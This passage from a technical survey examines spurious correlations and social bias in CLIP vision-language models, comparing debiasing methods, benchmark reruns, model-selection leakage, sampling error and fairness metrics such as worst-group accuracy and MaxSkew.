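The results only partly support Agarwal and colleagues' view that curated training data and smaller patches reduce background reliance. DataComp did slightly better than OpenAI's data with ViT-L/14 but much worse with ViT-B/32. Smaller patches greatly reduced the background-driven share for DataComp and SigLIP 2, but not for OpenAI's models on the new backgrounds. Large patches can also contain both object and background, which makes the attribution less precise.

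### Ambiguous words and writing in pictures

Background tests can only find shortcuts that someone thought to look for. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) instead searched CLIP's embeddings for shortcuts. They trained a sparse autoencoder to represent each embedding as a sum of at most 64 directions chosen from a set of 30,000. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable visual feature.

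If $a_j$ is the strength of direction $j$ in a picture and $y$ is the picture's similarity to a prompt, the direction's contribution is approximately

$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

Dreyer and colleagues measured how much each direction normally contributes for real examples of a class. They then looked for pictures that CLIP confidently but wrongly assigned to the class, and flagged any direction whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal.

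Checking the flagged features by hand revealed over 220 failures of four kinds. Some prompts have two meanings, such as "crane", and some contain a misleading part, such as "Egyptian" in "Egyptian cat". In other cases, CLIP responded to writing in the picture or to a spurious visual feature.

Dreyer and colleagues then tested how well CLIP separates real examples of each class from these misleading pictures. With text prompts, CLIP resisted spurious visual features better than linear classifiers trained on its embeddings, but it did worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the pictures. Larger models did better, and more detailed prompts also helped, especially against writing.

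However, the choice of test pictures favours this result because, as with CounterAnimal, each method does worst on pictures selected for its own kind of error. The spurious features include 50 from Spurious ImageNet, which were found using ImageNet classifiers, and a linear layer trained on ImageNet can learn the same ones. The ambiguous words came from a search for failures of CLIP's prompts, which a linear classifier doesn't use.

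A medical example gives clearer evidence that training can add a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. The classifier treated a red tint as a sign of a harmless lesion. Adding red to the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier after adding random amounts of the embedding direction for red, which made the tint useless as a clue during training. After that, adding red to the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

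### Fixes for Waterbirds on natural photographs

In natural photographs, CLIP relied on the presence of a baby to recognise a pacifier. Fine-tuning has fixed at least this shortcut, but it needed labelled examples of the two classes involved.

Object masks are the clearest case of a fix tested on both Waterbirds and CounterAnimal. When the true label was used to choose the mask, they nearly solved Waterbirds but left more than half of the CounterAnimal gap. AlphaCLIP's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard photographs and from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy ones, so masks helped with both groups even though the gap between them changed little.

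In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested removing feature directions from image embeddings on several datasets, including both of these. They used vector rejection, as RoboShot does, but estimated each direction from labelled images rather than text and trained a small network to classify the resulting embeddings. On natural photographs, they measured how well each direction detects its feature and whether removing it harms results on pictures that lack the feature. They used only artificial pairs of pictures, with and without the feature, to test whether removal corrects the bias.

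A linear support vector machine, which finds the widest margin between two sets of examples, produced directions that separated features well and overlapped little with one another. Removing these directions still did some harm to pictures without the feature, often more than removing directions from sparse autoencoders did. These results do not show whether removing features would close CounterAnimal's gap.

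CounterAnimal would also be a harder test for the text-based corrections than Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, a user describes two backgrounds, land and water, and corrects two class vectors. CounterAnimal has 14 kinds of background and 1,000 possible answers, and a background that makes one animal easier to classify can make another harder, as grass does for cheetahs and polar bears. Removing every background direction would also remove more of the information that distinguishes the animals, wherever the two overlap.

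## Reruns, model selection and hidden supervision

Most of the accuracies compared so far come from the papers that proposed the methods. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) provides a partial check by retraining the linear probes, adapters and versions of deep feature reweighting (DFR) that Zhang and Ré had tested. It compares them with its own method, which transforms image and text embeddings so that they depend less on the spurious attribute. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the original figure first and the rerun second.

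| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 7.9 → 13.2 ± 0.7 | 11.9 → 13.1 ± 0.9 | 65.9 → 65.4 ± 0.5 | 28.3 → 30.4 ± 1.5 |
| Adapter, cross-entropy | 60.8 → 63.0 ± 0.4 | 36.1 → 41.9 ± 4.5 | 78.4 → 76.1 ± 1.8 | 36.7 → 40.0 ± 5.6 |
| DFR, subsampled | 63.9 → 66.1 ± 5.5 | 76.9 → 80.9 ± 0.6 | 51.9 → 58.8 ± 0.8 | 76.3 → 78.7 ± 3.6 |
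| DFR, upsampled | 51.3 → 54.2 ± 6.2 | 89.6 → 89.9 ± 0.2 | 65.9 → 66.5 ± 0.8 | 83.7 → 83.9 ± 2.3 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 → 82.5 ± 0.9 | 90.0 → 88.4 ± 1.7 | 86.9 → 85.3 ± 2.3 | 84.6 → 83.9 ± 1.1 |

The contrastive adapter, Zhang and Ré's own method, scored 0.7 to 1.6 points lower than originally reported in all four of its reruns, while the other methods scored higher in 14 of 16. Tuning one's own method more carefully than its rivals would produce this pattern. On Waterbirds, the contrastive adapter still beat the better version of DFR by 16 to 19 points. On CelebA, it had originally led by 0.4 and 0.9 points, but in the reruns DFR led by 1.5 points with ResNet-50 and the two tied with ViT-L/14.

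Some differences between papers are much larger than the spread between runs. Subsampled DFR's score with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds rose by 6.9 points between papers, while the spread was only 0.8. Different ways of grouping the data may explain this, because Dehdashtian and colleagues used CLIP's guesses of the spurious attribute for methods that need group labels, whereas Zhang and Ré inferred groups from classification mistakes. But the score of the ResNet-50 probe, which uses no groups, also rose by 5.3 points, with a spread of 0.7. The spread across random seeds therefore understates how much a method's score can vary between papers.

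### RoboShot and text-guided translation

Ye and colleagues tested RoboShot and TIE*, the version of text-guided translation that predicts the background, alongside their own prompt-selection method. The table compares their results with those of Lu and colleagues, who proposed TIE*. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in percent before and after the correction.

| Method and encoder | Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues | Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues | CelebA, Lu and colleagues | CelebA, Ye and colleagues |
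|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot, ResNet-50 | 35.4 → 26.6 | 41.0 → 27.6 | 69.7 → 74.0 | 75.2 → 74.9 |
| RoboShot, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 → 54.4 | 27.5 → 39.3 | 78.9 → 80.5 | 68.9 → 75.2 |
| RoboShot, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 → 45.2 | 27.6 → 48.1 | 73.4 → 82.6 | 74.0 → 82.2 |
| TIE*, ResNet-50 | 35.4 → 34.1 | 41.0 → 34.1 | 69.7 → 75.3 | 75.2 → 65.8 |
| TIE*, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 → 61.2 | 27.5 → 55.8 | 78.9 → 82.6 | 68.9 → 69.1 |
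| TIE*, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 → 61.6 | 27.6 → 39.1 | 73.4 → 82.0 | 74.0 → 83.5 |

In both papers' Waterbirds results, the two methods help the vision transformers but lower ResNet-50's accuracy. With ViT-L/14, however, TIE* leads the other method by 16 points in Lu and colleagues' results and trails it by 9 in Ye and colleagues'. On CelebA, TIE* also lowered AltCLIP's worst-group accuracy from 80.2% to 48.6%.

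Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report the same CelebA results, to two decimal places, for almost every earlier method. Both probably copied them from Lu and colleagues, and small slips support this. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues print 60.84% for calibrated projection with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, but the gap beside it fits Lu and colleagues' 64.80%. Yalavarthi and colleagues give TIE* the same 84.60% as TIE with ViT-L/14 on CelebA, although the original score for TIE* was 81.98%. The three papers therefore provide only one measurement of these baselines.

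### How group labels enter through model selection

A method that trains without group labels can still depend on them for model selection. Suppose one setting gives 95% average accuracy and 60% in the worst group, while another gives 90% and 80%. A researcher without group labels sees only the averages and chooses the first setting. With group labels on the validation set, the researcher can choose the second and report a worst-group accuracy 20 points higher.

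A single setting can matter this much if it moves the decision threshold, and finding the best threshold requires some information about the groups.

The validation sets contain many group labels (1,199 on Waterbirds and 19,867 on CelebA). The original DFR method trains on these labels, so a method that uses them to choose its settings should be compared with a linear layer trained directly on the validation set.

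This dependence is easy to miss in FairerCLIP. With ViT-L/14, Dehdashtian and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 78.1% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA "without labels", meaning that training used neither class nor group labels. However, they chose the debiasing strength and two other settings on validation data with group labels. The choice of strength matters because they found that worst-group accuracy rises and then falls as the debiasing gets stronger.

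They also tested FairerCLIP with as little as 5% of the training data. On Waterbirds, that is about 240 pictures, and worst-group accuracy was 65.3%. They describe reducing only the training set. If they kept the full validation set, they had five times as many labelled pictures for choosing settings as for training.

Ye and colleagues' prompt selection has a milder form of the same problem. It needs no labels to run, but they chose to use one template per picture after comparing worst-group accuracy for five numbers of templates on Waterbirds and CelebA. They kept this default for every encoder, even though ResNet-50 did better on Waterbirds with five templates. The method also helped on two benchmarks they hadn't used to make that choice. Averaged over five encoders, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.9% on PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, and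 from 23.0% to 33.8% on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections.

Density-Aware Translation (DAT) sets the strength of its density correction to 10 on Waterbirds and 1 on CelebA. The version with guessed backgrounds uses 1 on both datasets. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list these values without explaining how they chose them.

Yalavarthi and colleagues choose the three main settings of their method, DIAL, without labels, so it doesn't need a labelled validation set. They search for the combination that scores best on a measure of how closely the image embeddings align with the spurious features. But this measure can't directly show how much class information the correction has removed.

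#### When the validation set has few rare examples

Waterbirds also makes model selection easier than it often is in practice, because its validation set splits each class evenly between backgrounds. With the training set's proportions, the 1,199 validation pictures would include about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. At 75% accuracy, the standard error for that group would be 11.6 points instead of 3.8, so settings that differ by five points would be hard to tell apart.

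Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, using image classifiers in general rather than CLIP. They kept the training and validation sets small and made the spurious correlation very strong in both. They then compared DFR and Group DRO, which trains on the worst group's loss, with three methods based on explanations of the classifier's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better, but the shortage of rare examples made it hard to choose settings reliably.

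Delzer and Bender also replaced the true group labels with labels they inferred by clustering maps of the image regions behind each prediction. This clustering struggled with complex features and very rare groups. Their results suggest that DFR's high scores on Waterbirds depend partly on that dataset's unusually well-balanced validation set, but they don't show how the CLIP methods would rank.

### What each method needs

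The table lists the information behind the published results. "Unclear" means that it isn't clear whether group labels guided the choice of settings.

| Method | Class labels | Group or attribute labels within the method | Group labels to choose settings | Named spurious attribute | Images from the dataset | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prompts | No | No | Sometimes | No | No | No |
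| Linear probe, ordinary adapter | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DFR with true groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contrastive adapter, Project-Probe-Aggregate | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| FairerCLIP | Optional | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning by Yang and colleagues | Yes | Optional | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text-only prompt tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | For choosing settings | Yes |
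| Calibrated projection | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| RoboShot | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| TIE | No | For every test picture | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| TIE* | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| DAT | Yes | For reference pictures | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompt selection by Ye and colleagues | No | No | For one default | No | No | No |
| DIAL | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

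Several of these papers call their methods "zero-shot", but they use the term differently. Lu and colleagues use it to mean without training, labels or language models, yet their best results use the true background of every test picture. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues define it as recognising classes the model has not seen before. DAT fits this definition poorly, because it compares each picture with labelled examples of the same classes. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that DAT still qualifies because the reference pictures don't change the model's parameters.

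Yalavarthi and colleagues say that DIAL needs no training, extra data or labels. However, it needs a sparse autoencoder trained in advance, and it can't process a single image in isolation because it finds unusual images by comparing them with the rest of the dataset. A variant, DIAL+, also finds the spurious features itself. Yalavarthi and colleagues list FairerCLIP among zero-shot methods, while Lu and colleagues and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues list it under fine-tuning.

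### Sampling error and small leads

If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on a group of $n$ test pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 75% accuracy on the 642 images of waterbirds on land, the standard error is 1.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 71.6% to 78.4%. A one-point lead on this group is a difference of about six images, and a two-point lead is about 13.

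Two methods tested on the same $n$ pictures tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the uncertainty in one method's lead depends on how often they disagree. If $b$ pictures are correct only under the first method and $c$ only under the second, the first method's lead is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Suppose it leads by 13 pictures, or about two percentage points. If $b=39$ and $c=26$, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. The standard error falls to 0.7 points if $b=16$ and $c=3$, and chance is then unlikely to explain the lead. Papers should report $b$ and $c$ as well as the two accuracies, which can't distinguish these cases.

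DIAL's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is higher than TIE's by 0.8 points with ViT-B/32 and 0.6 points with ViT-L/14. If blond men are the worst group, each difference amounts to only one or two images out of 180.

The spreads in Dehdashtian and colleagues' results measure how much a method's accuracy varies between training runs when the test pictures stay the same. They don't measure how accuracy would change with new pictures. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, FairerCLIP scored 86.0 ± 1.8 and the contrastive adapter 85.3 ± 2.3, so FairerCLIP's 0.7-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs.

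Taking the minimum over groups also makes measured worst-group accuracy slightly too low on average when a classifier's true accuracy is nearly equal across groups. If two groups of 642 pictures both have a true accuracy of 80%, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 79.1%.

### Label errors

Even a low rate of labelling errors can distort results for a small group when the mislabelled examples come from a much larger one. The CelebA test set has 7,535 non-blond men and 180 blond men. If annotators had wrongly marked 0.5% of the non-blond men as blond, about 38 of the 180 "blond men" would not be blond. A perfect classifier would then score only 79% on that group. The same error rate among blond men would mislabel about one of them.

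The contrastive adapter scored 88% to 90% on CelebA with ResNet-50, so it agreed with the labels for at least 88% of the blond men. Either the labels contain fewer errors than in this example, or the adapter learned from the training data where annotators usually draw the line between blond and light brown. Hair colour has no sharp boundaries, and a text prompt can't learn the annotators' line from the dataset, so some of its "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

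Waterbirds is less exposed to this problem because its test groups are closer in size. If 1% of the landbirds on land had the wrong class label, they would make up about 3.5% of the pictures labelled as waterbirds on land. Mistaking one gull species for another has no effect, because both are waterbirds. But the dataset assigns classes by species, so putting a whole species in the wrong class would affect both training and test pictures. A trained classifier could learn that mistake and score well, while a zero-shot classifier that recognised the birds correctly would lose accuracy.

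## What worst-group accuracy and social-bias metrics each measure

Label errors distort worst-group accuracy, and it is undefined without labels. A face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal, so a search for "a photo of a criminal person" has no correct answer, and accuracy can't be measured for any group. Social-bias research uses other metrics for such searches, some of which need only the demographic group of each person pictured.

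### Definitions and the labels they require

Let $Y$ be the correct answer (1 for blond), $\hat Y$ the classifier's answer, and $A$ the demographic group, with values 0 and 1. Demographic parity requires the classifier to answer 1 equally often for both groups:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1).$$

The formula for demographic parity does not include the correct answer. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting reliable borrowers from one group and unreliable ones from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. And if the true rate of positive cases differs between groups, demographic parity rules out a classifier that is always right.

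Their alternatives compare people who have the same correct answer. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, and the equal opportunity difference measures how far a classifier falls short of this:

$$\text{EOD}=\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=1)\big|.$$

Equalised odds, a stricter condition, also requires equal false-positive rates.

MaxSkew applies to ranked search results. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it for LinkedIn's searches for job candidates. If $r_{a,k}$ is group $a$'s share of the top $k$ results and $p_a$ is its desired share, then

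$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_a\,\log\frac{r_{a,k}}{p_a}.$$

In their example, 40% of the qualified candidates are men and 60% are women, but the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. The log-ratio is 0.29 for women and −0.69 for men, so MaxSkew is 0.29. (They print −0.3 for the men, which is the base-ten logarithm, although their formula specifies the natural one.)

Chuang and colleagues give every group the same desired share. They searched FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by sex, race and age, using ten prompts about people who are "good", "evil", "smart", "criminal" and so on. With equal desired shares, MaxSkew can reach at most $\log 2=0.69$ for two sexes but $\log 7=1.95$ for FairFace's seven race groups, so its values for sex and race are not directly comparable.

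| Metric | Needs correct answers | Needs demographic labels | What the researcher must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Yes | Yes | The groups |
| Equal opportunity difference | Yes, to find the true positives | Yes | Which answer counts as positive |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | Which answer counts as positive |
| MaxSkew@k | Only if the desired shares depend on them | Yes | The desired shares and $k$ |

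### How the metrics come apart

With two classes and two demographic groups, worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four rates: the true-positive and true-negative rates for each group. The equal opportunity difference compares only the two true-positive rates. The next table shows results for four imaginary classifiers of hair colour on CelebA's training set. The middle two correctly classify 95% of non-blond people of each sex.

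| Classifier | True-positive rate, men / women | Worst-group accuracy | EOD | Demographic parity gap | MaxSkew among people labelled blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not blond" | 0 / 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Finds half of the blond people | 0.50 / 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 10.0 points | 0.46 |
| Finds most of them | 0.85 / 0.95 | 85% | 0.10 | 20.2 points | 0.53 |
| Always right | 1 / 1 | 100% | 0 | 22.2 points | 0.63 |

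The third classifier is more accurate than the second on both blond men and blond women, but its equal opportunity difference is worse. The perfect classifier has the worst demographic parity gap and the worst MaxSkew. Of the people it labels blond, 94.3% are women, so its MaxSkew is $\log(0.943/0.5)$, or about 0.63.

High worst-group accuracy limits the equal opportunity difference. If worst-group accuracy is $w$, both true-positive rates lie between $w$ and 1, so the difference is at most $1-w$. For example, a worst-group accuracy of 90% guarantees a difference of no more than 0.10. But a small difference doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy, as the first classifier shows.

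#### Desired shares and the length of the list

The perfect classifier's MaxSkew depends on the desired shares. It falls from 0.63 to 0.48 if the desired share of women is their share of the whole training set, 58.1%, and to zero if it is their share of the blond people. Geyik and colleagues show that using the shares among qualified candidates roughly corresponds to equal opportunity, and using the shares among all candidates to demographic parity. They say that ethical, social and legal considerations should guide the choice.

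LinkedIn used the qualified candidates as the reference group. In a three-week test, re-ranking raised the proportion of searches with representative results from 33% to 95%, with no statistically significant change in the number of messages that recruiters sent. No such reference group is available for "a smart person", because nobody has labelled who is smart.

The number of results matters too. A list of 500 blond men and 500 blond women contains no mistakes and has a MaxSkew of zero, but it includes 36% of the blond men and 2% of the blond women, an equal opportunity difference of 0.34. A list of 57 blond men and 943 blond women would reduce that difference to about zero and raise MaxSkew to 0.63. A list of more than 2,774 results, twice the number of blond men, must include people who are not blond if it is split evenly between men and women.

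MaxSkew partly measures the composition of the image collection, even for a perfect classifier. *HSFM* (2026) uses a modified CelebA with 5,000 blond women and 100 blond men for training, and 100 of each for testing. If the desired shares of women and men are equal, a perfect classifier would have a MaxSkew of 0.67 on the training set and zero on the test set.

### Spurious correlation and intrinsic dependence

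FairerCLIP (Dehdashtian et al.) calls a correlation spurious if the target does not depend on the sensitive attribute, and gives hair colour and sex as an example. If the target does depend on it, the paper calls the relation an intrinsic dependence. Its example is high cheekbones and sex, because it says men typically have higher cheekbones. The paper offers no evidence for either claim.

Dehdashtian and colleagues test FairerCLIP differently depending on whether the class and the sensitive attribute are spuriously or intrinsically dependent. They report worst-group accuracy for hair colour and the equal opportunity difference for cheekbones, although CelebA has the labels to compute both metrics for both tasks. If FairerCLIP made the image embeddings fully independent of the sensitive attribute and the class vectors stayed fixed, its predictions would satisfy demographic parity, which Dehdashtian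 and colleagues reject as unsuitable for many practical situations. The debiasing strength therefore matters most when the dependence is intrinsic, because a classifier with fully independent predictions could not then be perfectly accurate.

Hair colour is a doubtful example of a spurious correlation. Photographs show hair as people wear it, so visible hair colour may depend on sex even if natural hair colour does not. If female celebrities dye their hair blond more often than male celebrities, perhaps because of fashion or casting, the dependence is intrinsic by FairerCLIP's definition.

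Other papers use a looser standard. *HSFM* calls the link between hair colour and sex spurious because most blond celebrities are women. *ExMap* (2024) predicts that models will learn sex as a spurious feature because blond men are rare in the data. By that standard, any attribute with very unequal rates could count as spurious, whatever the cause.

#### How the correlation arose

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give a causal definition. An association is purely spurious if changing the protected attribute would not change the label, or the other way round. They then ask which group metric is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person would get the same prediction if they belonged to a different group. The answer depends on how the association arose:

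- Under measurement error, the attribute affects the recorded label but not the true one, and the matching metric is demographic parity. In CelebA, this would happen if annotators called light brown hair blond more readily on women.
- Under selection on the label, the attribute and the label both affect who enters the dataset, and the matching metric is equalised odds. This would happen if blond men were less likely to become celebrities.
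- Under selection on the predictors, the attribute and the other inputs affect who enters, and the matching metric is calibration. Calibration requires that the same proportion of men and women whom the classifier labels blond really are blond.

If women dye their hair blond more often, none of these cases applies, because sex then affects the true label.

The counterfactual can also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for a Black defendant to have been White, since his neighbourhood, education and income might also have been different. In CelebA, one would have to decide whether a woman who dyed her hair blond would still have dyed it if she were a man.

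#### Whether the data can settle the question

Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that seem very different morally. In one, an insurer's most accurate score combines a person's driving record with their demographic group, which looks like profiling. In the other, the probability of repaying a loan depends only on income, which differs between groups, and the lender's score uses only income. They choose the numbers so that the correct answers, the groups and the scores have the same joint distribution in both situations. A test that uses only these three quantities cannot distinguish them. Worst-group accuracy and all the social-bias metrics defined above are such tests, so someone has to use knowledge of how the data came about to judge which dependence is legitimate.

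Some labels, such as "attractive" in CelebA, are matters of judgement, and using them as the correct answers means accepting the annotators' taste. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that CelebA's annotators marked 67.9% of women's pictures and 27.9% of men's as attractive. A classifier that reproduced these labels would have perfect worst-group accuracy and an equal opportunity difference of zero, but a demographic parity gap of 40 points. Chuang and colleagues also use "attractive" as one of their ten search terms, for which they expect equal shares of men and women.

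### When removing an attribute's influence helps both kinds of metric

If two groups are the same size and have equal true rates, a perfect classifier gets the best possible score on every metric defined here. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 200 blond people in each group. A classifier that treats a woman's face as evidence of blond hair might correctly label 190 of the blond women and 100 of the blond men, and wrongly label 80 other women and 8 other men blond. Suppose that after a correction it correctly labels 160 blond people in each group and wrongly labels 32 others in each group blond. Worst-group accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the equal opportunity difference falls from 0.45 to zero, and MaxSkew among the people labelled blond falls from 0.36 to zero.

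Makar and D'Amour (2022) connect fairness and robustness more formally in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*. They assume that the correct answer and the attribute both affect the image, as pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray, but that neither causes the other. If a classifier's score is independent of the attribute among people with the same correct answer, its average loss within each class is the same for both groups. Changing the proportion of men and women in a class then leaves the classifier's overall loss unchanged, so it is robust to changes in the correlation between the attribute and the correct answer.

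This robustness doesn't guarantee good accuracy, since a classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.50 in both groups can also satisfy the condition. But Makar and D'Amour prove that the most accurate of the robust classifiers satisfies the condition. They assume that the image contains features of the disease that sex does not alter. They say this assumption fails for heart traces, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults.

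When the true rates differ, "removing the influence" of an attribute can mean two incompatible things. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the true rates of blond hair in the two groups. If the true-positive rate $T$ and false-positive rate $F$ are the same for both, the difference in how often the classifier answers "blond" is

$$(p_1-p_0)(T-F).$$

It is zero only if the true rates are equal or $T=F$, and $T=F$ means the classifier's answer is unrelated to hair colour. A useful classifier therefore can't satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity on CelebA.

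Equal opportunity alone is compatible with demographic parity, but satisfying both can lower worst-group accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of the people in all four groups. To label the same proportion of men as women blond while keeping its true-positive rates, it would have to label 25% of non-blond men blond, which would reduce worst-group accuracy from 95% to 75%. If a classifier is perfect, any change that moves it towards demographic parity must lower accuracy in at least one group.

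### Whether social bias is a kind of spurious correlation

Chuang and colleagues treat social bias as a special case of spurious correlation. In CLIP, both can arise in the same way. If the text embedding of "a smart person" has a component along the direction that encodes sex, images of one sex rank higher for that prompt, just as a water background raises the score for "waterbird". The same projection formula can remove the sex component or the background component. Makar and D'Amour's result supports this view for tasks that have correct answers and meet their assumptions.

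The main objection is that the goals differ. On Waterbirds, a correction succeeds if CLIP classifies more birds correctly in the worst group. A search for "a smart person" has no correct answers to check against, so success depends on what share of the results each social group should have. A random ranking of an evenly divided collection would have a MaxSkew@1000 of only about 0.02, even though it ignores the query. A method can therefore lower MaxSkew by discarding useful information, whereas random guessing gives a low worst-group accuracy.

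Balanced results can also be harmful. If a search for "a criminal person" returns 500 men and 500 women, the results have a MaxSkew of zero for sex but still present 1,000 people as criminals because of their faces. Refusing to rank people for this query would be better than balancing the list. No comparable issue arises with image backgrounds.

The background category of every Waterbirds picture is known, but Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that gender and race are complex social constructs, and say they use fixed categories mainly because existing datasets do. Scoring each attribute separately can also hide imbalances between combined groups. For example, a list could contain 500 Black men and 500 White women when the desired shares are equal for the two races and for the two sexes. MaxSkew would then be zero for both attributes, even though the list included no Black women. Calculated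 over the four combinations of race and sex, it would be 0.69.

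## Methods tested on the other field's metrics

Few methods have results on both worst-group accuracy and a social-bias metric, and the two results usually come from different tasks. Calibrated projection, which removes described features from the class vectors, has worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA and MaxSkew scores on FairFace. FairerCLIP has results on all of these and on an equal opportunity test. For several other methods, the original paper reports only one of the two kinds of metric, and a later paper reports the other.

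### Projection and MaxSkew on FairFace

Chuang and colleagues computed MaxSkew (lower is better) on the top 1,000 results of each of their ten searches of FairFace's validation images, then averaged the scores. The table shows these averages as Dehdashtian and colleagues report them, along with FairerCLIP's.

| Method | ViT-B/32, sex | ViT-B/32, race | ViT-L/14, sex | ViT-L/14, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
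| Zero-shot | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.206 | 0.768 |
| Plain projection | 0.146 | 0.755 | 0.349 | 0.605 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.102 | 0.638 | 0.200 | 0.461 |
| FairerCLIP | 0.097 | 0.408 | 0.099 | 0.428 |

In a single search, a MaxSkew of 0.206 for sex means that about 614 of the 1,000 people shown are the same sex. Calibrated projection lowers this number to about 554 with ViT-B/32. With ViT-L/14, calibrated projection lowers it only to 611, and plain projection raises it to about 709.

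For race, calibrated projection helped the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, more. It reduced the largest group from about 308 people to 227 with ViT-L/14, and from 300 to 270 with ViT-B/32. An equal share for each of the seven groups would be 143. For age, MaxSkew fell from 0.797 to 0.641 with ViT-B/32 and from 0.703 to 0.662 with ViT-L/14.

MaxSkew doesn't indicate which gender is overrepresented, so the 0.349 could mean that plain projection either strengthened the original imbalance or reversed it. Projection could reverse the imbalance if the prompts for men and women give a poor estimate of the direction to remove, as in the earlier example where water came to count against "waterbird".

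FairFace also can't show whether the searches still find the right people.

### Searches with a known right answer

In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) used captioned photographs instead. They replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in each caption with "person", then used the edited caption to search for the matching photograph. Recall is the percentage of searches that return that photograph in the top five results. For MaxSkew, each group's desired share is its share of the collection. The table gives results for ViT-L/14.

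| Method | Flickr30K, MaxSkew | Flickr30K, recall | COCO, MaxSkew | COCO, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.203 | 91.0% | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| Plain projection | 0.141 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 74.5% |
| Calibrated projection | 0.143 | 85.3% | 0.138 | 75.2% |
| FairerCLIP | 0.122 | 87.9% | 0.102 | 76.8% |
| Lian and colleagues' method | 0.118 | 90.4% | 0.101 | 81.1% |

The groups are men and women on Flickr30K, and combinations of sex and skin tone on COCO. Calibrated projection made the Flickr30K results more balanced but lowered recall by 5.7 points. On COCO it lowered recall by 8.6 points and didn't improve the balance. However, differences in MaxSkew are hard to detect on COCO because the collection has only 1,368 pictures. The top 1,000 results include most of them, so no group can exceed 1.368 times its normal share, and MaxSkew can't be higher than 0.31.

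With the same encoder, plain projection lowered MaxSkew for sex on Flickr30K but raised it on FairFace. The effect evidently depends on the prompts and images as well as the method.

Lian and colleagues suggest that recall is lost because plain projection removes everything the prompts span, including the concept they share. For example, if "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" have the embeddings $c+a$ and $c-a$, where $c$ represents the doctor and $a$ the sex, plain projection removes $c$ as well as $a$. Their own method uses only the difference, $2a$.

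It also keeps part of the component along the difference between the groups. The formula sets the share it keeps equal to the resulting loss of similarity to the original embedding, divided by the loss under full removal. If the component's length is between 0.1 and 0.6, that share is 38% to 40%. The method therefore behaves much like a projection that removes about three fifths of the difference.

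### Equal opportunity for high cheekbones

Dehdashtian and colleagues retrained several methods to predict high cheekbones on CelebA and measured the gap in true-positive rate between men and women. All values are in percent.

| Method | ResNet-50, average accuracy | ResNet-50, gap | ViT-L/14, average accuracy | ViT-L/14, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.5 | 5.8 | 48.8 | 2.8 |
| Linear probe | 84.8 | 19.0 | 84.8 | 14.0 |
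| Adapter, cross-entropy | 85.3 | 11.0 | 84.6 | 14.0 |
| DFR, subsampled | 83.2 | 4.2 | 84.1 | 7.4 |
| DFR, upsampled | 83.6 | 4.1 | 84.1 | 6.6 |
| Contrastive adapter | 84.2 | 1.0 | 83.6 | 6.3 |
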